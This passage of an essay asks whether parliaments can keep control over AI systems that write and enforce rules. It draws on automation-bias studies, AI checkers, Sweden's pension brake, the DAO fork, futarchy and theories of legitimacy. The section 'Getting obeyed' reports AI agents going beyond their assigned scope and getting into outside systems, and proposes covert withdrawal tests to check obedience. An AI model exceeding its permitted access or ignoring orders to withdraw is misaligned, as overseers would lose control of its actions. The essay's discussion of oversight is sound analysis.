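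A reviewer may also let an error pass because fixing it takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some had to supply the right answer whenever they flagged a wrong one, which made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Attitudes to AI mattered even more, and sceptics caught errors more reliably than people who liked it. A parliament could apply both results by letting members object to a rule without having to write a better one, and by including some AI sceptics on the committee.

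However, in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants didn't follow advice more often when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. Automation bias may therefore be partly a tendency to accept any advice that looks competent, which would describe how MPs already treat statutory instruments. If so, AI would increase the amount of advice that people accept unread rather than introduce a new weakness.

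### Setting AI to check AI

A committee that can't read 10,000 changes will be tempted to have an AI system read them, and then it has to trust that system. If it tests the system with a second AI system, it has to trust the second one. The chain of checks ends only when people check something themselves or accept an output they can't assess.

A checker is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the drafter. Two checkers that each miss 40 percent of harmful changes would together miss 16 percent if their errors were independent, but 40 percent if they missed the same ones. Language models' errors are far from independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly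 correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so using a checker from a different company helps less than one would hope.

The best reply to the regress is that finding a fault is harder than confirming it. The committee has to trust a checker that reports only that rule 4,112 is bad, but if the checker reports that clause 3 leaves out people who rent from relatives, a member can read the clause. Competing systems can exploit this difference. In an experiment that Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, two language models that could read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, and human judges who couldn't read the story chose between them. The models could quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine. The judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who answered without help. But the questions had right answers,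 and a quotation could often settle them. Whether landlords or tenants should pay for a new boiler is not that kind of question, and the more persuasive system might win the argument without being right.

Even a mediocre checker would help the committee catch many more harmful changes. Suppose it flags 80 of the 100 harmful changes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,900 harmless ones, for 278 in all. If the committee used its 200 readings on flagged changes, it would catch about 35 harmful ones a month instead of about one.

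The other 20 are the problem, because the checker misses them and nobody will ever read them. The committee could reserve 50 of its 200 readings for changes the checker passed. It would then catch about 26 of the flagged faults instead of 35, but over a year it would have roughly even odds of finding at least one fault the checker missed. I would want the opposition parties to choose those 50 and run their own checker, since they gain most from embarrassing the government.

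### Sweden's pension brake

Sweden has let a formula cut people's pensions. The formula isn't AI, but it was supposed to work without politicians, and parliament has still stepped in when it disliked the result.

Swedish public pensions normally follow average wages. Each year the pensions agency divides the system's assets, including the value of future contributions, by what it owes. If the ratio falls below 1, an automatic brake reduces the next adjustment. In an example from the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report*, wages rise by 4 percent and the ratio is 0.99, so pensions rise by 2.96 percent (1.04 × 0.99 = 1.0296). Settergren (2019), in *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism*, explains why the designers left no room for judgment. They expected that if an intelligent, forward-looking assessment ever showed that a cut was needed, political pressure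 would break either the rules or the people applying them.

The test came quickly, when share prices crashed in 2008. The ratio fell to 0.9672, and the rules called for a cut of 4.6 percent in January 2010. *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis* (Sundén, 2009) reports that the five parties behind the pension system began discussing how to soften the cut almost as soon as the agency published the ratio in March 2009. They proposed to value the system's reserve funds at a three-year average instead of the latest market price. Several agencies objected that this would make the ratio less accurate, but Parliament passed the change in October.

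| | Original rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −4.6% | −3.0% |
| 2011 | −1.7% | −2.8% |
| 2012 | +0.8% | −0.5% |

Together, these projections put pensions in 2012 about 5.5 percent below their 2009 level under the old rules and 6.2 percent below it under the new ones. The Center for Retirement Research (2011) pointed out that adjusting more slowly at first requires a larger adjustment later. Politicians also worked around the formula. When pensions fell in 2010, 2011 and 2014, lower taxes reduced or even cancelled the loss each time, according to Settergren.

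Parliament had nearly everything that virtual control requires. The warning was a single published number, and anyone could see what it meant for a pensioner. Members had nine months before the cut, a standing group of parties that understood the system, and a choice of remedies that included changing the tax code. The agency applied the new rule once it became law. An AI system that revised thousands of benefit rules every month would provide none of these conditions unless someone designed it to.

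The case also gives some support to the designers, who feared that politicians would protect current pensioners, who vote. Politicians did protect them, and a parliament that can override any rule can also override good ones. Still, members kept the brake, and in 2026 they added an accelerator. IPE, a pensions news service, reports that the new law will share out part of any surplus once the ratio exceeds 1.15, and that nobody in parliament moved to oppose it.

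### Reversing a theft on Ethereum

Ethereum is a ledger shared by many computers, along with programs that move its currency, ether, when their conditions are met. Its design makes completed transactions irreversible. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, without managers who could step in.

On 17 June 2016, somebody began to drain the fund. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, explained that the attacker asked the program to split off a share of the fund and then repeated the request inside the first one, collecting ether many times in one transaction. The stolen ether had been worth nearly $80 million before the price began to fall, according to Reason (2016). But the program's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing it for at least about 27 more days.

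The community's first remedy, a software change meant to freeze the money, had a serious security flaw. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, warned that attackers could use it to make the network run code for free and crowd out legitimate transactions. The remaining option was a hard fork, in which the network's computers adopt new software that rewrites the outcome. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make that decision. In an online poll, 87 percent of the vote, weighted by ether holdings, favoured the fork. Lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025) put turnout at 5.5 percent.

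The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that it moved about 12 million ether, including funds that friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. About 85 percent of miners, who run the computers that add transactions to the ledger, joined the fork. But some people did not obey the override and kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had most of the stolen ether, according to Fortune (2016). The foundation put its resources behind the new ledger. Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) justified this by citing the poll and other signs of support.

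The delay had nothing to do with theft, but it saved the investors by giving people time to try one remedy, find that it was dangerous and agree on another. A legislature could provide the same protection by requiring a delay before any irreversible action under an AI-made rule, such as closing a business or deporting someone. A delay matters less for fines because the state can repay them, as Australia eventually did.

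Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues against Pettit that the power a people needs to resist domination by its government would also let it dominate any individual. The majority that took ether from a thief could have taken it from an unpopular investor. Likewise, a parliament strong enough to withdraw any AI-made rule could withdraw one that protects a minority, so minorities would still need courts to protect them.

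### Getting obeyed

When a parliament repeals a rule today, it relies on officials to stop applying it. Most do, because they accept that the law binds them and could lose their jobs if they didn't comply. If AI systems apply the rules, somebody has to make sure that every system stops applying a repealed rule, including any that have copied it into their own instructions.

A parliament also cannot assume that AI agents will stay within their instructions. During 2026, leading AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned scope, in some cases by getting into computer systems outside their tests. None of these agents was administering taxes, but their developers knew the systems well and were watching for trouble, and most ministries could not match that expertise or oversight.

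An AI system's record of following orders is weak evidence that a government can withdraw the system's rules, because a system that would ignore certain orders looks the same as a fully obedient one until it receives one of them. The only way to find out whether the power works is to use it now and then. A parliament could withdraw a minor rule a few times a year, without warning the people who run the system, and have auditors check that the notices and fines under that rule stop. It could also require that the officials with the power to cut off an AI system's access to payments and penalties be able to do so without that system's help.

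### Expiry dates, trial stages and people who remember how

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so inaction ends the law. Rousseau similarly wanted assemblies held on fixed dates, each opening with two votes that nobody could suppress, on whether to keep the present form of government and on whether to leave it in the hands of those now running it. Britain has long treated its army this way. The legislation that keeps the armed forces in being expires unless Parliament renews it, which it does every year.

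Sunset clauses for AI should cover the whole arrangement, as Rousseau's questions did, rather than each rule change. At 10,000 changes a month, giving each one an expiry date would produce 120,000 renewals a year, which members would approve in bundles. In 2022 the British government proposed to let thousands of laws inherited from the European Union lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved them. By the following May it had dropped the general deadline and listed about 600 for repeal instead. Members could prepare for a single vote every few years on whether an AI system should go on writing housing rules.

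A vote on whether to renew AI-made rules means little if letting them lapse would cause chaos. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the drafter of a proposal gains the most when the fallback is worst for voters, and a lapsed tax system is among the worst fallbacks. A sunset clause therefore has to specify replacement rules, such as the last set that people wrote, and someone must still be able to administer them.

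Delegating rule-making to AI in stages keeps the human alternative available for a while. A parliament might let an AI system set reporting thresholds in one region for two years while officials go on setting them elsewhere, and then vote on whether to extend it. Members could compare the two methods in practice, which they couldn't do just by reading about them, and the old method would still have staff. But each stage tends to create people who want the next one, and a trial in one region can't show what happens when every region depends on the same system.

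Eventually the comparison ends, and people start to lose their skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported this in 2025 among experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have contributed, but the decline took only months. Tax officials who hadn't assessed a case by hand for ten years would presumably lose more of their skill.

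The volume of cases can also make an automated system hard to withdraw, even if officials still have the skill to do the work. Robodebt processed as many cases in a week as officials had once handled in a year. An agency that grew used to that pace couldn't return to the old one without dropping about 98 percent of the cases. That might be acceptable for debt notices, most of which should not have been sent, but not for welfare payments.

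Keeping enough people would be expensive but not unreasonable. If one analyst can examine two rule changes a day, the committee would need five analysts to examine 200 a month, and a little over 200 analysts to examine the 8,333 needed for a 50% chance of catching a single bad one. The agencies would need many more people, who would have to decide some real cases by hand every week to stay in practice. A finance minister looking for savings would see hundreds of officials doing work that a machine does in seconds, and would struggle to justify keeping them until parliament voted no and they were needed.

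## Whether people can set the goals and leave the means to AI

A parliament that can't read 10,000 rule changes a month might instead decide what the rules should achieve, such as safer roads or cheaper housing, and let machines find rules that achieve it. This sounds sensible, because most tenants know they want lower rents, but very few know how a change in deposit rules would affect them. Under this approach, statutes would be less detailed, whereas Sanders and Schneier hope AI will help legislatures write more detailed ones.

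Two proposals that predate today's chatbots describe what such a legislature would do. One relies on betting markets, and the other on software that gives each person individual instructions.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposed a form of government he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a number called national welfare and oversee the agencies that measure it. They could start from GDP, a country's total output, and add things like health, leisure and the state of the environment. Anyone who paid a fee could propose a policy. Betting markets would estimate national welfare with and without the policy, and if the estimate with the policy was clearly higher, it would immediately become law without a vote.

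Suppose the welfare number runs from 0 to 1 and somebody proposes looser planning rules. In one market, people trade an asset that pays $1 times the welfare number, but the market cancels every trade if the country doesn't adopt the new rules. A trader who expects welfare of 0.64 under those rules will buy at any price below 64 cents. A second market trades the same asset but cancels every trade if the country does adopt the rules. If the price settles at 62 cents in the first market and 60 cents in the second, traders on balance expect the new rules to help. Traders who are wrong lose money, and Hanson expects this to silence people who know little about the subject.

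The representatives' one remaining task is to choose a formula for measuring welfare. In doing so, they would also decide how far to redistribute income, even if they never discussed taxes. One of Hanson's sample formulas adds up the square roots of different groups' output. If a rich group produces 100 and a poor group 25, the square roots are 10 and 5, so welfare is 15. A policy that changed the two figures to 81 and 40 would lower total output from 125 to 121, so a country that measured welfare by GDP would reject it. A country that used the square-root formula would adopt it, because welfare would rise to about 15.3. In *Futarchy*, a short summary of the idea, Hanson accepts that the system could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what speculators think will achieve it.

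The speculators could be AI systems. If they forecast better than people, they would win most of the bets and in effect choose most of the laws, though the representatives would still refine the formula.

Hanson bases his case for markets on their record. Election markets came closer to the result than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and an internal market at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. But those markets forecast elections and printer sales, and traders soon learned the results. A futarchy would have to forecast a nation's welfare over decades, under a law that may never pass. Hanson helped to design a market that would have forecast events in the Middle East depending on American policy, but its opponents labelled it "terrorism futures" and it had been cancelled by the end of July 2003.

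No country has tried futarchy, but *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) lists it among the decision methods of organisations that run on shared ledgers, as the DAO investment fund did. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that even in these organisations, a few people might choose the values built into a market that the members then approve in a routine vote.

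*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that always adopting the policy with the higher forecast can also reward false forecasts. Suppose policy A trades at its true value of 60 cents, while policy B trades at 30 and one trader knows it is worth 50. If she bids B up to 50, A still wins, the market cancels all trades on B, and she earns nothing. But if she waits until just before the market closes and bids B up to 61, B becomes law. She profits because she paid about 46 cents on average for assets worth 50, and the country gets the worse policy.

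Other traders could stop her if they had the time and the knowledge. A more reliable solution is for the government to choose the policy at random, with a high probability of picking the one with the best forecast, so that a bet on any policy might count. The government would then occasionally have to enact a law that was forecast to do harm, and explain why to the people it harmed.

The law professor Michael Abramowicz suggested a "predictocracy", which *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* compares with Hanson's scheme. Legislators would vote on actual bills, as they do today, but their votes would have no immediate effect and would serve only to discipline a market that wrote the laws. Although they would at least look at real texts, they would become something like examiners of the system that governs.

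### A command for every situation

The second proposal is the microdirective, a command for a specific situation, such as a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one driver on a rainy Tuesday. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett expect machines to turn complex legislative goals into a vast catalogue of such commands. They explain the steps in a later essay. The legislature passes a law that states only a general objective. Software collects data about the driver, the car, the road and the weather, and calculates the speed that best serves that objective. The dashboard then displays the speed limit in time for the driver to obey it.

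According to Casey and Niblett's *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, road signs already show the progression. A yield sign leaves the driver to judge what is safe. A stop sign gives every driver the same crude order. A smart traffic light uses traffic data to show either red or green.

This arrangement has an advantage over officials' discretion. If a government has fixed the objective in advance and excluded people from the later steps, it can't invent a reason afterwards to punish a driver it dislikes. Casey and Niblett also cite a study of bail decisions, based mainly on data from New York, in which an algorithm assessed defendants' risk more accurately than judges did. Courts using it could have detained fewer people and still had less crime. Casey and Niblett think bail suits the method because lawmakers can state a measurable objective for it.

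Before the software starts, the legislature must list everything it cares about and give each item a weight, which it can usually avoid doing. Casey and Niblett note that a system told only to minimise car accidents would set the speed limit at zero.

They describe a way to avoid having to state an objective, which is to train the software to predict what judges would have decided and make those predictions law. But the software would copy the judges' shared biases. Few people would go to court when they already knew the outcome, so the software would have hardly any new judgments to learn from, and the law would change little.

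People would also adapt to the software. *To Thine Own Self* argues that personalised law works as designed only if nobody gains by changing their behaviour to suit it. If experienced drivers got higher speed limits, a beginner in a hurry would have a reason to drive under her mother's profile.

A legislature might have very little law left to make. Timothy Endicott, in a post for the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, observes that if everyone had their own norms, a community might have only one general norm left, the one that gives force to the machine's commands. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The death of law?*, accept that some personalisation is worth having, but only where it respects people's agency. The objective in the statute would also be general, so how much law the legislature still made would depend on how much that objective settled.

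### The price of a minute

Suppose a traffic system could shorten each of 10 million daily trips by one minute by raising speeds slightly. It predicts that the change would cause 0.1 extra deaths a day, or about 37 a year. Travellers would save about 167,000 hours a day in total, which is about 1.7 million hours, or 190 years, of travelling time for each person killed.

Legislators can require drivers to keep to a "reasonable speed" without deciding whether this trade of deaths for saved time is worthwhile, but people who set an AI system's objective have to decide. If they require at least 1 million hours saved per death, the system raises the limits, and if they require 3 million, it leaves them alone. They must also decide whether 60 people who each save a minute have gained as much as one person who saves an hour, and whether the death of a child on the pavement counts the same as that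 of a driver who chose to speed.

Vague wording can leave people unsure what a law allows. After Congress dropped the national speed limit in 1995, Montana replaced its daytime limit for cars with a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" manner. Three years later the state's supreme court struck this down because drivers couldn't tell what speed it allowed, and the legislature went back to a number. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that such uncertainty shrinks as computers get better at predicting how courts will apply a vague law. That would help drivers, but judges would still decide how much risk is acceptable to save a minute of travel.

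Officials often set the trade-off between travel time and deaths already. Transport departments in Britain and the United States publish money values for an hour of travel and for a prevented death, and use them to compare road schemes. If a department values an hour at $20 and a prevented death at $13 million, preventing a death is worth 650,000 hours, and the system accepts the extra minute of travel. One advantage of explicit objectives is that putting the number in a statute would move this choice from a technical manual to the legislature, and legislators would have to defend it to the families of people killed on the roads.

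They could settle on a number without agreeing about the value of life. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, mention setting such thresholds with procedures based on the median. Suppose five members would demand 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 million hours for a death. The middle figure, 1.5 million, becomes law and the speeds go up. The most cautious member gains nothing by exaggerating, because the middle figure is still 1.5 million if she writes 40 million instead of 4.

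### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

Two councillors vote to limit a street to 20 miles per hour, one to protect the children at the school and the other to help residents who can't sleep. They agree on the means but disagree about the end, which is the reverse of the assumption behind Hanson's slogan.

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such bargains incompletely theorized agreements. People who differ on fundamental questions can often agree on a particular result, each for their own reasons. They can also agree on an abstract phrase, such as "reasonable speed", while expecting different things from it. Sunstein thought these agreements help people who disagree deeply to live under the same law without telling the losers that their deepest beliefs are wrong.

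The councillors' agreement would break up if they had to give software an objective. A limit meant to protect schoolchildren should be low at half past eight in the morning and can go up at night, while one meant to let people sleep should be lowest at two in the morning. The councillors would have to discuss this difference, which the fixed limit had let them ignore, and one of them might withdraw support.

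Casey and Niblett concede much of this. They write that conventional lawmaking may endure where people disagree about a law's purpose, as in criminal sentencing, where retribution and deterrence call for different sentences. They also ask whether a law is legitimate if nobody can identify its purpose. But the 20 mph limit has two purposes, and both are reasonable.

Politicians bargain over numbers every year when they pass a budget, and councillors could bargain over goals in the same way, giving children's safety a weight of 0.6 and sleep 0.4 as they might divide money between schools and parks. But a councillor knows roughly what a park costs, whereas she can't judge a weight of 0.4 until she sees what it does to the traffic. The software could show her, street by street. If she then adjusted the weight until the speed limits looked right, she would be choosing the limits and working backwards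 to an objective that produced them.

### Finding out what one wants

People often learn what they want by looking at ways of getting it, and they can't judge a goal sensibly without thinking about the means. The philosopher John Dewey illustrated this in 1939 with Charles Lamb's comic tale of how people discovered roast pork. A house burned down with the pigs inside, and the owners touched the meat and licked their fingers. From then on, they built houses around pigs and burned the houses down whenever they wanted pork. Dewey thought the story was absurd because the people valued the meal without considering what they destroyed to get it.

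Henry Richardson applied a similar idea to government in his 2002 book *Democratic Autonomy*. He argued that citizens and officials should reason about the ends of policy as they work out how to pursue them, and should be ready to revise those ends. For example, a town might ask for shorter journeys and learn that the quickest way to get them is to close the Saturday street market. Residents who had never listed the market among their values might then discover that they would rather keep it and put up with the traffic. They hadn't said so when the council set its objective because the question hadn't come up.

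Hanson answers part of this. Representatives wouldn't need a complete theory of welfare, because they could start with GDP and amend it whenever someone showed that a new definition would lead to better choices in actual or imagined cases. He would also let a second prediction market veto a policy if it predicted harm to welfare as the representatives would define it a year later. If speculators expected the town to regret closing its market and rewrite its objective, the veto would keep the town's market open.

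This makes futarchy more flexible than its slogan suggests, but it depends on someone noticing the loss. When a street market closes, the people who shopped there notice and complain. When a system considers a better option and discards it, people don't see what they have lost. To learn from the means, a legislature would have to see some of the rejected options, perhaps with how each scored against the objective, and spend time debating them. It would then be doing a fair amount of the work it had hoped to hand over.

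### When the measure drifts from the purpose

English hospitals once had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients waited in queues of ambulances outside, because the four hours didn't start until they came in. The economist Charles Goodhart had observed more generally in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control.

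A system that sets rules could do this without anybody intending to cheat. If it has to reduce the average time of a car journey, it may find that strict rules for nervous or elderly drivers work well. Those drivers are slow, so when they give up driving, their journeys are no longer in the data and the average falls.

Hanson replies that several agencies could measure the same thing, with the median as the official figure. The constitution could forbid policies that change how agencies measure welfare. Representatives could include things that are hard to measure, such as the beauty of city centres, by having independent commissions rank them. He adds that any government that learns from crude statistics runs the same risk.

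A simple calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose the true effects of proposals and the errors in measuring them are unrelated, follow bell curves centred on zero, and vary equally. On average, half of any policy's measured gain is then real, so choosing by a bad measure is still better than choosing at random. But this assumes the errors are accidental. A system that searches through millions of possible rules for the highest score is likely to find the few whose measured gain is nearly all error, like the rule about nervous drivers. The legislature would have to keep checking, by some means other than the score, whether life had improved as the score rose.

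### Software that votes for each citizen

If legislatures struggle to state goals, AI might collect them directly from the public. Liat Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that knows its owner's opinions and votes on every bill accordingly. Owners could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in on matters they cared about. The agents would make direct democracy possible in a large society, where Lavi considers it otherwise unworkable because nobody has time to study every law.

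In a study published in 2024, Jairo Gudiño and colleagues tested how well language models can make the predictions that such a scheme needs. They asked Brazilians to choose between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, and trained the models to predict choices they hadn't seen. The models' predictions were more accurate than assuming that everyone supports whatever their preferred candidate proposes. In an early version of the paper, the models were between 69 and 76 percent accurate, and were most accurate for liberal and college-educated people.

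Whether that is good enough depends on whose delegates vote wrongly. Suppose 60 percent of citizens support a bill. If every delegate has a 75 percent chance of voting as its owner would, 55 percent of the delegates vote in favour, and the bill passes. But suppose delegates are right for 70 percent of the supporters and 85 percent of the opponents, perhaps because the opponents went to college. Then supporters' delegates cast 42 percent of all votes in favour, and opponents' delegates mistakenly add another 6 percent. The bill fails with 48 percent of the vote, although 60 percent of citizens support it.

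Citizens could correct an AI delegate if they noticed it misrepresenting their views, but they would be using one to avoid following every bill. On many bills, such as one about animal feed labels, a citizen would have no opinion for the delegate to represent. The delegate would then choose a position itself, and if most delegates ran on a few companies' models, they might all choose the same one.

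Lavi takes several other dangers seriously, including people who feed the agents false information. Her answer on privacy is less convincing. She notes that many people already post their political views on social media and suggests that the wish for anonymity has declined. But people choose what to post, while a useful delegate would also have to know the opinions its owner hides from an employer. She calls power the most pressing problem, because leaders strong enough to set up the system would have to give up their power to it.

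Even perfect delegates would leave some work undone. Take three citizens, or three equal groups:

| | Spend more | Raise taxes | Borrow more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Three citizens, Ana, Ben and Carla, each have a coherent plan, but their delegates, voting on one question at a time, decide to spend more money without raising or borrowing it. Somebody then has to ask each citizen what they would give up, as elected representatives do when they negotiate a budget.

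### Statements that a group can accept

Software may be able to help with the negotiating too. In October 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a study of a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

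In one experiment, researchers asked some participants to act as mediators, and group members preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Outside judges also rated the system's statements as clearer and fairer. The groups were less divided after the process, and the successful statements followed the majority view while including the minority's objections. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population.

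Beating an amateur 56 percent of the time is a modest win, and the system didn't check whether the statements were true. Participants had nothing at stake, since no law followed from what they signed. Still, a parliament or minister could learn something from a statement that people on both sides of a question accept.

Finding wording that everyone can endorse would be a poor objective for a machine, though. The system would be rewarded for finding phrases like "reasonable speed", which get support because they leave open how much a minute of travel time is worth. The resulting statement might give a legislature an incompletely theorized agreement, but the legislature would still need to decide what to do with it.

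Later work has tried to preserve disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice* (2025), Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia used a language model to produce a short list of statements, chosen so that groups with different opinions were represented in proportion to their size. They tested the method on opinions about improving a city and on reviews of drugs. Representatives can use such a list to see what the camps are, but not to determine which camp should win or what compromise the others could accept.

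### Principles written by the public

Citizens could also try to set goals for AI systems in general, before anyone uses those systems to make rules. Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed a training method called Constitutional AI, in which it writes down principles and trains a model to prefer answers that fit them. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects that this lets a private company make political choices for everyone. He proposes that the public draft the document through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that the law require or strongly encourage developers to use it in training all the most advanced models in the country.

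Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a small version of this in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's through Polis, an online platform for finding where opinions agree. The resulting document shared roughly half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written itself, and Anthropic trained a model on it. The public wrote the principles, but Anthropic decided to consult them, chose the platform, and turned the votes into a form it could use for training.

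Abiri thinks a public constitution would ease two problems, because people could read and debate the principles behind decisions they can't follow, and those principles would come from their own political community. He acknowledges that the reasoning behind a single decision often stays hidden under Constitutional AI. A principle such as "avoid harm" also leaves open how to weigh different harms, as a vague statute does. A model trained on it will act as if a life were worth some number of hours, and neither the citizens who wrote the principle nor the engineers can look that number up.

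People can test whether an AI system respects their stated wishes. Bachmann and colleagues treat the system as a voting rule that takes a situation and the stated wishes of everyone concerned, and produces an outcome. Researchers can then check it against standards they already apply to elections. For example, the system shouldn't choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one, and nobody should do worse by stating a preference than by keeping quiet. Equal treatment isn't enough, because a system that ignores everyone also treats them equally. Since no AI system will pass every time, testers would count how often it fails.

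A parliament could use the method on itself. Auditors would take a copy of the traffic system, replace the members' objective with the opposition's, and see which speed limits changed. If the weight given to a death rose from 1 million hours to 3 million and the limits stayed the same, the members' vote on the objective would have been a formality. Such an audit needs access to the system, which is typically controlled by a company. Bachmann and colleagues exclude whoever controls the system from their list of voters, because the controller ultimately decides how the system treats everyone else's wishes.

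## Whether good rule by AI could be legitimate

Auditors might find that an AI traffic system follows the objective that members of parliament gave it, and that the roads are safer than ever. A driver could accept both findings and still ask what right the system has to set her speed limit.

Suppose a country has let an AI system write and enforce its housing rules for ten years. Rents have fallen, fewer people sleep on the streets, and fire deaths have halved. Landlords' and tenants' groups agree on these figures. Then Ruth, who lets a terraced house to five people, gets an order to reduce the number to four. She must ask somebody to leave or pay a fine. She has no evidence that the order is a mistake, and given the system's record it probably isn't, but she wants to know why she has to obey it.

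Her question is about legitimacy, meaning an institution's right to impose binding rules on people. People can have a duty to obey a parliament's housing law even if the law is foolish, but a neighbour who gives excellent advice about fire safety can't fine anyone who ignores it.

### Results, procedures or both

Danaher sorts theories of legitimacy into three families. Instrumentalists think a procedure is legitimate because of what it achieves. For them, the housing system is legitimate if it prevents more fires than any alternative. Proceduralists doubt that anyone can identify the ideal outcome in advance, so they judge a decision by how it was made, especially whether the people it affects could follow the process and contribute to it. Ruth had no part in the process, and for a pure proceduralist the lower death toll doesn't make up for that. Mixed theories require both good results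 and a decent procedure.

Danaher holds a mixed theory because judging legitimacy by outcomes alone or procedure alone gives strange answers in some cases. If only outcomes counted, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. A purely procedural theory would allow a process that plainly led to a terrible decision, as long as it treated everyone with respect. He adds that the line between outcome and procedure is blurred, since one could count the witness's suffering as an outcome. Ruth's lack of a say could likewise count as an outcome of the housing system.

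Much writing about automated government skips this debate. In *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) find that theorists often treat a system as legitimate because it is accurate, fair, expert or efficient, or because the public accepts it. Stone and Mittelstadt think the real question is why the people who control such a system are entitled to make its decisions.

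### From expert to boss

The American philosopher David Estlund studied an older version of the problem, which he called epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Danaher reconstructs the case for it in four steps:

1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and we should judge the procedures' legitimacy by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which decisions will lead to the good outcomes.
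3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, giving authority to the knowledgeable makes decisions more likely to be legitimate.

Estlund presents this as a threat to anyone who judges governments by results. The first two steps are hard to deny when applied to housing. Fewer fire deaths are better than more, and fire engineers know more than most people about preventing them.

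He thinks the argument fails at the third step, which infers that someone has a right to give orders because they know best. He calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy. In his view, the people subject to a procedure need a justification for it that they can understand and couldn't reasonably reject. "They know better than you" isn't enough, because reasonable people disagree about who knows better and may suspect the experts of serving themselves.

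If an AI system replaces the engineers, suspicions of bias may become easier to test, because auditors can put thousands of invented cases through a system, which they can't do with a ministry. But the argument also becomes easier to accept gradually. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out that the knowledgeable needn't be a permanent class. They may have an advantage on one kind of decision for a few years. A country could therefore hand housing decisions to AI this year because the figures look good, then parole, then school admissions, without ever having to decide that AI is generally wiser than its citizens.

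### Danaher's argument

Danaher builds a parallel argument about algorithms:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for participation and understanding.
3. Therefore, reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. People used to store books with books and furniture with furniture, so a new worker could learn where things were. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less room and speeds up orders. Everyone understands the purpose, but no worker can find anything without the software. He fears that public decisions will likewise move from systems that people can more or less follow to ones they can't.

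The hard question is how much Ruth has to understand. She could know the system's purpose, which is to prevent fires. She could also know which facts counted against her house, such as its single staircase and the tenants' portable heaters. Or she could know how the model combined those facts, down to billions of numbers. Danaher thinks knowing the purpose isn't enough, because a state that regards citizens as moral equals can't justify coercing them just by assuring them that the method works. He thinks they must be able to examine and dispute the factors, though he doesn't require that they know the billions of numbers.

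Designers could try to build systems that meet this standard, but Danaher sees three obstacles: companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each new program sits on top of many others. He also considers the objection that the people who design these systems are the real rulers. He doubts that even the designers would fully understand the systems, and says that if they did, the country would merely have an epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, with programmers in charge.

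### Resistance and four ways to adapt

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to politicise such systems and even sabotage them. Danaher doubts that this could work, because the technology that collects the data is everywhere and people hardly notice it. He also thinks that giving the systems up would have moral drawbacks. Short-staffed tax offices catch more evasion with algorithms, and the money pays for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices. He even suggests that majorities dislike it because they would rather face officials who are biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't go as far as Zarsky, since designers can build in their own prejudices, but he thinks a possible gain in fairness counts against giving the systems up.

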